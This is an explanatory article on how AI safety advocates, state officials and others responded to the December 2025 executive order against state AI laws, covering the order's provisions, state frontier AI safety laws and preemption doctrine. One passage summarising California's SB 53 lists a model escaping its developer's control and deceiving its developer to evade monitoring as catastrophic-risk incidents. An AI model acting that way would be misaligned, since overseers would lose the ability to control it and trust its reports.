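# How AI safety advocates answered the December 2025 executive order against state AI laws

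## The order of 11 December 2025 and the state laws it threatened

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14365, "Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence", on 11 December 2025 to curb state regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). It instructed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and told other agencies to look for ways to use federal grants and rules against those laws. The order put at risk much of what AI safety advocates had worked for. Groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaign for laws against severe harm from advanced AI, had backed state bills for this purpose. Some of the bills became frontier AI safety laws, which impose safety, disclosure or incident-reporting duties on developers of the most capable models. California enacted one, SB 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed another,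 the RAISE Act, eight days after the order, and Illinois followed in July 2026.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It is not a statute, which only Congress can pass. Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, explained that a president can use such an order to announce policy goals and direct officials to pursue them, but generally cannot use it to preempt state law. When a state law conflicts with valid federal law, the federal law preempts it, meaning the state can no longer enforce it. Congress can preempt state law by statute, and a federal agency can sometimes do so by regulation if Congress has given it the power.

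Trump's order therefore left every state AI law intact on the day he signed it. The law firm Baker Botts made the same point to its clients in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*. Section 9 of the order limits officials to steps "consistent with applicable law". Some early coverage was unclear on this point. The subtitle of Arroyo's *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (2025), a summary on the legal site Lawfare, described the order as "blocking the enactment and enforcement" of state rules.

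### Reasons and instructions

Trump gave his reasons in section 1 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argued that American companies are in a race with foreign adversaries and cannot win it under "cumbersome regulation". He said that state-by-state lawmaking creates "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes", which makes compliance harder, especially for start-ups. He also claimed that state laws increasingly require companies "to embed ideological bias within models", and gave the example of a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination", which he said "may even force AI models to produce false results". His last objection was that some states "impermissibly regulate beyond State borders". Trump wanted Congress to set a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until it did, the administration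 would act against "the most onerous and excessive" state laws.

The complaint about a patchwork has some force, since a company that sells one product nationwide has to follow every state's laws. But the number of bills makes the problem look bigger than it is. MultiState (2025), in *Key Takeaways from the 2025 Elections and 2026 State Partisan Control*, counted more than 1,000 state AI bills in 2025, of which only a small fraction would have imposed broad mandates on AI developers. Most of the new state laws dealt with narrow matters such as deepfakes and fraud.

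Sections 3 to 8 contain the order's instructions. Section 3 gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the order's policy. Trump suggested arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it, but he also allowed any other ground the Attorney General might find. Attorney General Pam Bondi created the task force on 9 January 2026, one day before the deadline.

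Section 4 gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws. The law firm Jenner & Block calculated the deadline as 11 March 2026 in *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws and those the Task Force should consider challenging. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and laws that may force developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The department could also use the evaluation to praise state laws that promote innovation.

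Section 5 concerns federal funding for states. In section 5(a), Trump gave the Commerce Department the same 90 days to issue a notice about the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), through which the federal government grants states $42.45 billion for internet access. States with laws on the "onerous" list were to lose their non-deployment funds, the BEAD money left over after networks are built, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". Bullock cites an estimate of more than $21 billion for these funds. Section 5(b) is broader and vaguer, and it set no deadline. Every federal agency was to review its discretionary grants and determine whether it could reserve them for states that either pass no conflicting AI law or sign a binding agreement not to enforce the one they have while the grant runs.

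Sections 6 and 7 assigned tasks to the chairmen of two independent regulators. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees telecommunications, was to open a proceeding on whether to set a national standard for what companies must report and disclose about their AI models. Such a standard would override conflicting state laws. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, had until 11 March to issue a policy statement explaining when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to a model's truthful outputs.

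Under Section 8, David Sacks, Trump's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, were to draft a recommendation that Congress enact a uniform federal framework preempting conflicting state laws. Trump set no deadline, and the recommendation has no legal effect unless Congress enacts it.

Much of this depended on the Commerce evaluation. Only states with laws on its list stood to lose BEAD money under section 5(a), and the FCC's 90 days began only when the Commerce Department published the list, so a late list would delay the FCC. The Task Force could sue over a law even if it was not on the list. Sacks had a part in each of the six sections, usually as someone the responsible official had to consult.

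### Two defeats in Congress

Trump turned to an executive order after Congress had twice refused to preempt state AI laws. The first attempt was in the 2025 budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which the House passed with a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Senate rules bar mainly non-budgetary provisions from such bills, so Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, made the moratorium a condition of funding. States would have had to observe a "temporary pause" to remain eligible for additional BEAD funding, according to *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* on Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

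Accounts differ on how much money this put at stake. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill held $42 billion in broadband grants hostage, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a release that gives her side. Bullock reads the final drafts more narrowly, as putting a state's BEAD grants at risk only if it chose to take a share of $500 million in new funding. Under the order, a state could lose non-deployment funds even if it had accepted no new money.

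Opposition came from both parties. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors spoke against the moratorium, as did groups ranging from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who worried about the moratorium's effect on state laws protecting children's online safety and privacy, negotiated a compromise with Cruz that would have cut the term to five years and exempted some laws. The deal collapsed during the final night of voting. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the moratorium, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against. Cruz and other backers of the measure also voted to strike it after the deal collapsed, so fewer than 99 senators opposed preemption itself.

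In the autumn, the White House and technology companies made a second attempt, pressing for similar language in the annual defense policy bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. On 2 December House Majority Leader Steve Scalise told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the language, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Negotiators then left the proposal out of the compromise text, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. Axios' *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws* (2025) counted this as the administration's second major defeat of the year on the issue.

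By then the order already existed in draft. On 18 November Trump had complained on Truth Social that "overregulation by the States" threatened investment in AI. The administration circulated a six-page draft the next day (Hendrix, *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025), and it leaked at once. *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* (Axios, 2025) noted that an order would have far less force than legislation, which helps to explain why the administration kept pressing Congress while it held the draft in reserve.

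### From the leaked draft to the signed text

The draft had a blunter title, "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". The news site Transformer obtained it, and a LessWrong post, *Rumored Trump EO*, reproduces the text, which the poster transcribed with ChatGPT. The draft's instructions to agencies are nearly the same as those in the signed order. The statement of reasons changed most, in ways that directly concern safety advocates.

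The draft first attacked California's SB 53, calling it "a complex and burdensome disclosure and reporting law" that rested on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might "pose significant catastrophic risk". It blamed such laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture is the bending of regulation to serve the companies it is supposed to restrain, so the draft was accusing these proponents of stirring up fear of AI to get rules that suited them. The draft also quoted SB 53 loosely. In the act, the words "pose significant catastrophic risk" occur in a finding about models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, which might need further legislation.

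None of this is in the signed text. Colorado's is the only state law Trump criticized there, and neither SB 53 nor catastrophic risk appears. Bullock called the revision a minor win for people who worry about severe AI risks. He estimated that it lowered the chance that the administration would target SB 53 from "virtually certain" to "merely probable". His caution seems right, because the order's operative sections still fit SB 53 well. SB 53 is a disclosure law, and both the Commerce evaluation and the proposed FCC standard were to deal with disclosure.

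Some smaller edits narrowed the order slightly. The Task Force was now to challenge only state AI laws inconsistent with the order's policy, whereas the draft had covered "State AI laws" without qualification. Agencies no longer had to take "immediate steps" to review their grants, but they now had to consult Sacks about them. The complaint about states regulating beyond their borders replaced the draft's complaint that the strictest states would dictate national policy.

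The addition that drew the most attention was an exception for child safety. Section 8(b) bars Sacks and Kratsios from proposing to preempt "otherwise lawful" state laws on child safety, on AI computing and data center infrastructure (apart from general permitting reforms), on a state's own purchase and use of AI, and on "other topics as shall be determined". The draft had no such list. The exception applies only to the legislative recommendation, so the text does not stop the Task Force from suing over a child-safety law or an agency from withholding a grant because of one. Some right-leaning commentators replied that officials would choose to leave such laws alone. Bullock doubted that a blanket policy of sparing child-safety laws would work, because the category is loose and states could recast many of the laws the White House dislikes to fit it. Frontier AI safety laws are not on the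 list, unless the administration adds them as one of the "other topics".

### The laws at risk

*California SB 53* (2025), a frontier AI safety law reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation, applies to developers of "frontier models", defined as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have heavier duties. They must publish and follow a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes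 its developer's or user's control.

Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The act protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers. Bullock described SB 53 as a light-touch law that requires protocols like those every frontier developer already publishes. That is a fair description of the documents' content, since a developer largely writes its own framework. But the act also makes these voluntary promises enforceable, because the state's attorney general can seek a penalty from a large developer that breaks its own framework.

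New York's RAISE Act took its present form after the order. The legislature passed a first version in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now follows SB 53 almost word for word in its definitions and the duty to publish a framework. It adds an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Large developers must fund the office and file a statement with it naming their owners and contacts.

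Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 seven months after the order. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) at the law firm Skadden, describes it as the third state law of this type and the first to require independent audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally titled, requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. The duties to publish a framework and to commission an audit begin on 1 January 2028.

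| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Time limit if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ownership statement to the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
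| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

These laws partly support Trump's complaint about 50 discordant regimes. A company can write one framework for all three states, because they ask for the same ten topics, but it still faces different reporting deadlines, filings and audit rules. Levi and colleagues themselves describe an "emerging patchwork". The worry about start-ups is weaker, because a start-up that trains smaller models has no duties under any of the three acts, and the million-dollar penalties apply only to companies above the revenue threshold. Each act also lets a developer meet the state's incident-reporting duty by complying with a federal standard that the state accepts as equivalent or stricter, although Illinois requires that standard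 to include independent audits.

*The Federal Regulatory Landscape for Artificial Intelligence*, a research note from the Colorado General Assembly, identifies Colorado's SB 24-205, "Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence", as the law that Trump singled out. As Bullock summarizes it, the law made companies that build or deploy certain AI systems take "reasonable care" to prevent algorithmic discrimination against consumers, and keep extensive records of their efforts. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavors people because of a protected characteristic. Bullock thought it a bad law, but found nothing in it that required a model to produce a false answer. Governor Jared Polis, the Democrat who signed it, disliked it enough to support broad federal preemption, and Colorado has since repealed it.

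The two types of law are open to different legal challenges. An anti-discrimination law concerns how an AI system treats the people it affects, so a challenger can at least argue that it pushes companies to change what their models produce. That was the theory behind the FTC statement in section 7. The theory hardly applies to SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which contain no rule about the content of a model's answers. Because these three laws compel companies to publish and report information, they are open to the First Amendment objection in section 4, and they would conflict with an FCC disclosure standard if the commission had the power to adopt one. The claims about interstate commerce and the threats to federal grants could be used against either type of law.

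## Who opposed the order and what they said

Safety advocates were one part of a much wider opposition. Unlike the other opponents, they want laws against severe harm from advanced AI and have worked to get them through state legislatures. The clearest example is Encode, which calls itself "a small advocacy team". It formally sponsored SB 53, which in California means championing a bill from outside the legislature, and it helped pass the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a nonprofit whose president is Brad Carson, and the Future of Life Institute, one of Encode's funders, are also safety advocates. Economic Security California Action is a less clear case, because it co-sponsored AI safety legislation in Sacramento in 2025 but cares as much about companies that use algorithms to fix prices. The legislators who wrote the bills spoke for the same cause: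 Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, and Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, who carried the RAISE Act in New York.

Most of the other opponents had no special interest in frontier AI safety laws. Civil liberties, consumer and privacy groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) worry more about discrimination, fraud and surveillance. EPIC has contested every federal attempt to preempt state AI laws since the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). Child-safety groups such as Common Sense Media wanted to protect laws on chatbots and social media. Governors, attorneys general and state legislators of both parties defended their states' power to legislate.

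The Institute for Law & AI belongs to neither group, because it analyses the law and does not run bill campaigns. In the institute's commentary on the leaked draft, *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption*, Bullock (2025) thought the interstate commerce argument against frontier AI safety laws would probably fail. But he admitted that he did not "know for certain" whether the administration could withhold broadband money from states. The advocates rarely admitted such uncertainty in their public statements.

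### Replies to the leaked draft

A draft of the order leaked on 19 November 2025, giving opponents about three weeks' notice, and ARI replied that evening. The news service MLex logged ARI's statement just after midnight, London time, in *AI group blasts leaked draft White House order* (2025). In *Trump Admin Leaks Draft AI Law Preemption Exec Order*, ARI's MacKenzie quoted Carson calling the draft "obvious overreach", because Congress had "explicitly rejected AI law preemption attached to broadband funding". Carson said the public wanted "basic safeguards on AI, not a wild west for Big Tech".

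Other groups replied the same night. Hendrix reported that Travis Hall of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said the president "cannot preempt state laws through an executive order, full stop". Alejandra Montoya-Boyer of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, called the order a "free pass" for the administration's "tech billionaire buddies". The next day Public Knowledge, a consumer group, called the draft "illegal and illogical".

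Public Citizen's *Legal Analysis of Leaked Draft AI Preemption Executive Order* noted that the draft did not "directly preempt or invalidate any state AI law". It predicted that the lawsuits and funding conditions would instead discourage states from passing AI laws.

Much of that month's campaign targeted Congress, where Republicans were trying to add preemption to the defense bill. Republican leaders had reportedly urged Trump to delay the order while they tried, according to NewsNation's *Trump signs order to fight state AI laws*. In the week of the leak, hundreds of organizations, including tech workers' unions, consumer nonprofits and educational institutions, signed letters urging Congress not to block state AI regulation, CNN's Duffy reported in *Trump renews effort to block states from regulating AI*.

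The advocates could draw on a network from the summer's fight over the moratorium. During that fight, ARI helped organize one coalition of more than 130 advocacy groups and another of 260 state legislators, and helped gather over 25,000 voter petitions. Encode says it built and still runs the coalition against preemption in Congress. During the defense-bill fight, parents, faith leaders and whistleblowers spoke out alongside unions and state lawmakers.

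Ron DeSantis, Florida's Republican governor, objected to the push for preemption the day before the draft leaked. He called it "federal government overreach" and "a subsidy to Big Tech", and said it would stop states from protecting children and from controlling data centers' use of power and water. New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, attacked the draft, accusing the White House of trying to "shield big corporations", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025).

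### Replies to the signed order

When Trump signed the order on 11 December, Carson called it a "dud", both politically and legally. In *President Signs Preemption Executive Order*, an ARI statement published by MacKenzie, he predicted that it would "hit a brick wall in the courts" because it relied on an interpretation of the Constitution "cooked up by venture capitalists over the last six months". He also objected that the order attacked state safeguards "without any replacement at the federal level".

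Michael Kleinman, the Future of Life Institute's head of US policy, said AI companies were "operating with impunity" while other businesses, from drug manufacturers to hair salons, have to meet basic safety rules. James Steyer of Common Sense Media pointed out that seat belt requirements began as state laws. Government Technology's *Trump Signs Executive Order Reining in State AI Regulation* included both statements.

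Wiener had expected the new AI Litigation Task Force to target SB 53. On the morning of the signing, he and 19 other California lawmakers sent a letter asking their colleagues in Congress to resist preemption. After Trump signed the order, Wiener called it "ridiculous" and promised to fight the administration in court if it tried to enforce the order. Bores, who was running for Congress, accused Trump of "throwing the door wide open" to out-of-control AI development. Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* (2025) reported that he wanted Congress to set up guardrails "before it's too late".

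Gounardes was more partisan. In the New York State Senate's *Trump's Reckless Ban on State AI Safeguards Puts Americans' Safety at Risk* (2025), he said the order "benefits nobody except Big Tech billionaires" and that Republicans had no plan for a national safety standard. Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action similarly called the order "short on substance" but "a giant blank check" for technology executives in Economic Security Project Action's *Trump's Executive Order Hands AI's Future to Big Tech Billionaires* (2025).

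A civil rights coalition stressed in a joint statement that discriminatory AI products disproportionately harm Black people and other people of color (Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Leading Civil Rights Organizations Respond to Executive Order Seeking to Bar States*). EPIC's *Executive Order Outlines Concepts of Plan for AI Regulation* criticized Trump for alluding to many of AI's risks without offering solutions. Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America called blocking state regulation an "unpopular, undemocratic, and dangerous idea" that had repeatedly failed in Congress (*CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on AI Preemption*).

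State officials mostly said they would continue regulating AI. A spokesperson for Illinois Governor JB Pritzker called the order "unlawful" in the Daily Herald's *Illinois leaders 'won't back down' following Trump order limiting AI regulation*. State attorneys general warned in a letter that courts would strike down any claim by a federal agency to preempt state AI laws, according to *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a legal briefing. DeSantis told a roundtable on 15 December that he was "not concerned" because, he said, the order did not apply to states directly and Florida would win any lawsuit. State lawmakers in both parties said much the same that week, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). Six months later, states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

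Trump's populist supporters pitched two alternative drafts to the White House in the week of the signing, Axios reported, but failed to change the order. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, said that David Sacks was "completely" misleading the president on preemption. On 17 December Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a bill with ten co-sponsors to bar the administration from spending federal money on the order. Axios thought Republicans were unlikely to support it, even though many Republicans in Congress agreed that states should be free to regulate while there is no federal standard.

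### Four kinds of objection

The statements make four main objections, and most groups made more than one.

| Objection | Safety advocates and bill authors | Others |
|---|---|---|
| The order is unlawful | ARI, Wiener | ACLU, Center for Democracy and Technology, Public Knowledge, DeSantis, Pritzker's office |
| It goes around elected legislators | ARI, Future of Life Institute, Economic Security California Action | ACLU, Consumer Federation of America |
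| It leaves no rules in place | ARI, Future of Life Institute, Bores, Gounardes, Economic Security California Action | Public Citizen, EPIC, Center for Humane Technology |
| It serves large companies | ARI, Gounardes, Economic Security California Action | Public Citizen, Consumer Federation of America, Leadership Conference, Center for Humane Technology |

Opponents who called the order unlawful argued variously that a president cannot displace state law, that the interstate commerce theory is wrong, and that agencies cannot attach new conditions to old grants. Some critics also exaggerated what Trump had done. Gounardes's office described the order as "banning state-level AI regulations", and the press release that carried Olle's statement said Trump was attempting a ban. The order itself did not ban anything, so opponents could fairly call unlawful only a step that an agency might take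 under it, such as withholding a grant.

The complaint that the order was undemocratic rested on the Senate's 99-1 vote against a plan to tie broadband money to state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the ACLU said Congress had rejected the policy "not once, but twice". The Future of Life Institute later called the order an "end-run around Congress" in its *Head of US Policy on the White House AI Legislative Recommendations*. This objection is most persuasive against the order's broadband provision, since the Senate had voted down that kind of plan. It is weaker against the AI Litigation Task Force, because the Justice Department needs no new vote in Congress to ask a court whether a state law is constitutional.

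Most of the advocates also complained that Trump was attacking state rules with nothing to put in their place. The Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design, warned of "a vacuum for accountability" in *CHT's Response to President Trump's Executive Order on State AI Preemption* and cited two teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots. Public Citizen called federal AI regulations "virtually nonexistent" in *Trump Grants His Greedy Big Tech Buddies' Christmas Wish*. Members of Congress had introduced more than 100 AI bills in 2025 without passing a comprehensive law. However, the order would create a vacuum only if lawsuits or funding threats against the states succeeded.

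There is evidence for the charge that the order served large companies. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for preemption for months, according to Bloomberg Law. Transformer's *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* reported that the draft's interstate commerce provision closely resembled an argument Andreessen Horowitz published in September. But a company's interest in a policy does not make the policy wrong, and smaller firms also wanted relief from state laws.

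### The case for one national rule

Sacks championed the order inside the White House, and Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the fight for the moratorium, joined Trump at the signing. There, Trump said that AI companies needed "one source of approval or disapproval" and could not go to 50 different ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent justified the order by saying, "It is pass/fail versus China."

The policy case for preempting state AI laws does not depend on how Trump put it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) looked at how Congress had treated earlier technologies, from nuclear power to genetically modified food, and found that it preempted state laws for three main reasons: to keep conflicting laws from fragmenting a national industry, to stop outlier states from in effect setting rules for everyone else, and to use federal expertise, especially on national security. All three apply to frontier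 AI. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so a strict California law can govern a product that Texans use, though they had no vote on the law. The federal government knows more than any state about bioweapons and foreign cyberattacks.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, added that AI systems benefit from scale and become more useful as more people use them. He argued that fragmented rules can limit these benefits by making it harder to share data, win users and make systems work together (Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*).

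Complying with many different state laws is hardest for start-ups, because they have fewer lawyers. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, called the patchwork of state laws "an existential threat to Little Tech" in its *AIN Executive Order Statement*, though it accepted that states have a role in regulating how people use AI. TechNet, a group of technology executives, complained of a "maze of conflicting and unworkable requirements". Castro (2025), in *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, a statement from the Center for Data Innovation, defended the order as "prudent and justified" as long as Congress failed to act.

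Some people who wanted a national rule disliked the use of an executive order to get one. Morgan Reed, president of The App Association, a trade group for small technology firms, said in *ACT The App Association Statement on Executive Order on State AI Laws* (2025) that a long court fight over an executive order "isn't any better" than a patchwork of state laws. Reed wanted Congress to act, and pointed to Europe, where small companies were waiting six to nine months longer for new AI tools. That example supports a light rule more than a uniform one, since the EU's AI Act is a single law for the whole bloc.

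The advocates answered the start-up argument by pointing to which companies their laws cover. Gounardes's office stressed that the RAISE Act applies only to the largest AI companies, and SB 53 and SB 315 likewise don't regulate small developers. This defends those three laws well, but not state AI regulation in general. A small company that sells hiring software, for example, has to account for an Illinois law on discrimination and disclosure in employment decisions, and for whatever other states require.

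Opponents doubted that state laws were slowing the industry in its competition with China. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, found "little evidence to date" that the laws had significantly affected the pace of development. In CSIS's *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, he called preemption "a worthwhile goal" and conceded that the patchwork of state privacy laws already burdens small businesses. But he objected to attacking state laws before a federal framework existed, and noted that Congress had been working on a privacy law for more than 20 years. Trump had also weakened his own argument by letting Nvidia sell its second-most advanced AI chips to China. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute warned that such sales could dilute America's biggest advantage, as LAist's *Trump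 seeks to preempt state AI laws via an executive order* reported.

Opponents also appealed to public opinion. Mehta cited a Gallup survey in which 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent put speed first. The survey does not show whether people would rather have federal or state rules.

The draft order had accused proponents of laws like SB 53 of using fear to win rules that suited them. Encode's policy of refusing money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies partly counters that accusation. Two of the largest developers were also lobbying to stop state laws, which fits the accusation poorly.

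### Where the advocates differed

Opponents of the order disagreed about how dangerous it was. Carson dismissed it as a dud, and the Future of Life Institute later judged it "fairly weak" without Congress. Gounardes and Olle described a serious threat to public safety. Both views could be right, because a weak legal threat can still deter legislators from passing laws. Bullock thought the funding provisions had the most potential to affect state lawmaking, and he expected them to work better on Republican states than on Democratic ones. Small conservative states with large rural populations need the broadband money, while California and New York can afford to lose it. On that reasoning, the three existing frontier AI safety laws were fairly secure, and the order was more likely to stop a new law in a poorer state.

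Opponents also differed over which harms to put first. Encode names bioweapons and loss of human control alongside harm to children, and Gounardes's office quoted the International AI Safety Report's warning about "society losing control over general-purpose AI". Carson's statement on the signed order instead named "kids, workers, consumers, and the American public", and did not mention catastrophe. His emphasis suited a coalition that included parents, unions and conservative governors, but it also gave the White House a chance to appeal to part of that coalition. At the signing, Sacks said the administration would leave child-safety laws alone and push back on the most onerous state laws, according to Hendrix (2025), in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. That promise offered the parents something but did not help the defenders of SB 53. The Future of Life Institute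 did not believe it, and later accused Sacks of working to kill child-safety bills, most notably in Utah.

Opponents of the order disagreed most over whether Congress should ever preempt state AI laws. Economic Security California Action asked Congress to reject "any federal preemption of state AI regulations". The Center for Humane Technology wanted states left free while federal officials developed national standards, which leaves open what should happen to state laws once those standards exist. Carson had objected to preemption without a replacement, a complaint that a strong enough federal law could resolve. Wiener went further in that direction in February 2026, telling a Washington conference that SB 53 would make a good national standard (Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026)).

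## Can a president or a federal agency set aside a state law?

Opponents of the order disagreed about whether Congress should ever preempt state AI laws, but they agreed that a president cannot do so alone. Their argument is short:

1. Only the Constitution, a treaty, a federal statute or a rule that an agency makes under a statute can displace a state law.
2. Congress has passed no statute that displaces state AI laws or lets an agency displace them.
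3. The order therefore displaces no state AI law.

The first premise follows from the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, which places the Constitution, federal laws and treaties above state law. A president's policy is not on that list, and an agency's rules count as federal law only if Congress authorized them. In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the FCC had tried to override state rules on how telephone companies depreciate their equipment. The Supreme Court ruled against it, holding that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress gives it some. Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell and 20 other attorneys general cited the decision in a July 2026 comment to the FTC (Massachusetts Attorney General, 2026).

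*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) describes states as still acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation" in December 2026. But older federal statutes on fraud, discrimination and communications also apply to AI companies. A state AI law that conflicts with one of these statutes is preempted, even if Congress did not have AI in mind when it passed the statute. Without new legislation, the administration's best chance of preempting a state law is to find such a conflict.

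### Express, field and conflict preemption

Courts recognize three kinds of preemption. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate something. Campbell's comment cites the federal cigarette law, which bars states from imposing their own health requirements on the advertising of properly labeled cigarettes. The ten-year moratorium that the House passed in 2025 would have expressly preempted state AI laws.

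Congress can also displace state law without saying so, by regulating a subject so thoroughly that courts infer it left the states no room. This is called field preemption, and it applies to the radiation safety of nuclear power plants. In such a field, even a state law that agrees with the federal rules is invalid. If Congress created a federal license for frontier models, with detailed safety standards, a court might strike down a state license for the same models on this ground. No federal statute regulates frontier models in that way today.

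Under conflict preemption, a state law fails if a company cannot obey both it and a federal law. For example, if a federal statute barred developers from publishing details of a model's hacking abilities, a state could not require them to publish those details. A state law can also fail because it is an obstacle to what Congress was trying to achieve, even if a company could comply with both laws. Obstacle preemption is harder to predict, because judges have to decide what Congress's purpose was and how much interference is too much.

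### The limit on presidential power

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading case on what a president can do without Congress. During the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them 6 to 3. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and that neither gave Truman that power.

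Later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. Jackson thought presidents have the most power when Congress has authorized what they do and the least when they act against its expressed or implied will. He called the cases in between, where Congress has been silent, a "zone of twilight". He put Truman's seizure in the weakest category because in 1947 Congress had considered seizure as a way to deal with strikes and had chosen other methods.

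Advocates can draw an imperfect parallel with Congress's two refusals to preempt state AI laws in 2025. In 1947 Congress passed a labor statute that set out different procedures, whereas in 2025 it passed nothing on the subject, and the House had voted for the moratorium. A judge could reasonably treat that as silence rather than a prohibition. A president who claimed to cancel state AI laws would still need to find the authority in the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce.

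*Medellín v. Texas* (2008) is closer to the AI dispute because it involved a conflict between a president and a state. President George W. Bush had issued a memorandum telling state courts to follow a ruling of the International Court of Justice on Mexican nationals in American prisons. Texas refused, citing its own rules of criminal procedure. The Supreme Court sided with Texas because no statute or treaty gave Bush the power to override those rules.

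The best precedent for the other side is a foreign affairs case, *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003), in which the Court struck down a California law that made insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe around the time of the Holocaust. No statute preempted the law, but it interfered with a settlement policy that presidents had pursued through agreements with Germany and other governments. Since Trump justified his order partly by citing a race with foreign adversaries, his lawyers might try to extend *Garamendi* to AI disclosure laws. They would have trouble because the order implements no agreement with a foreign government, and in *Medellín* the Court read such cases narrowly, as concerning the settlement of claims.

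### What the argument leaves standing

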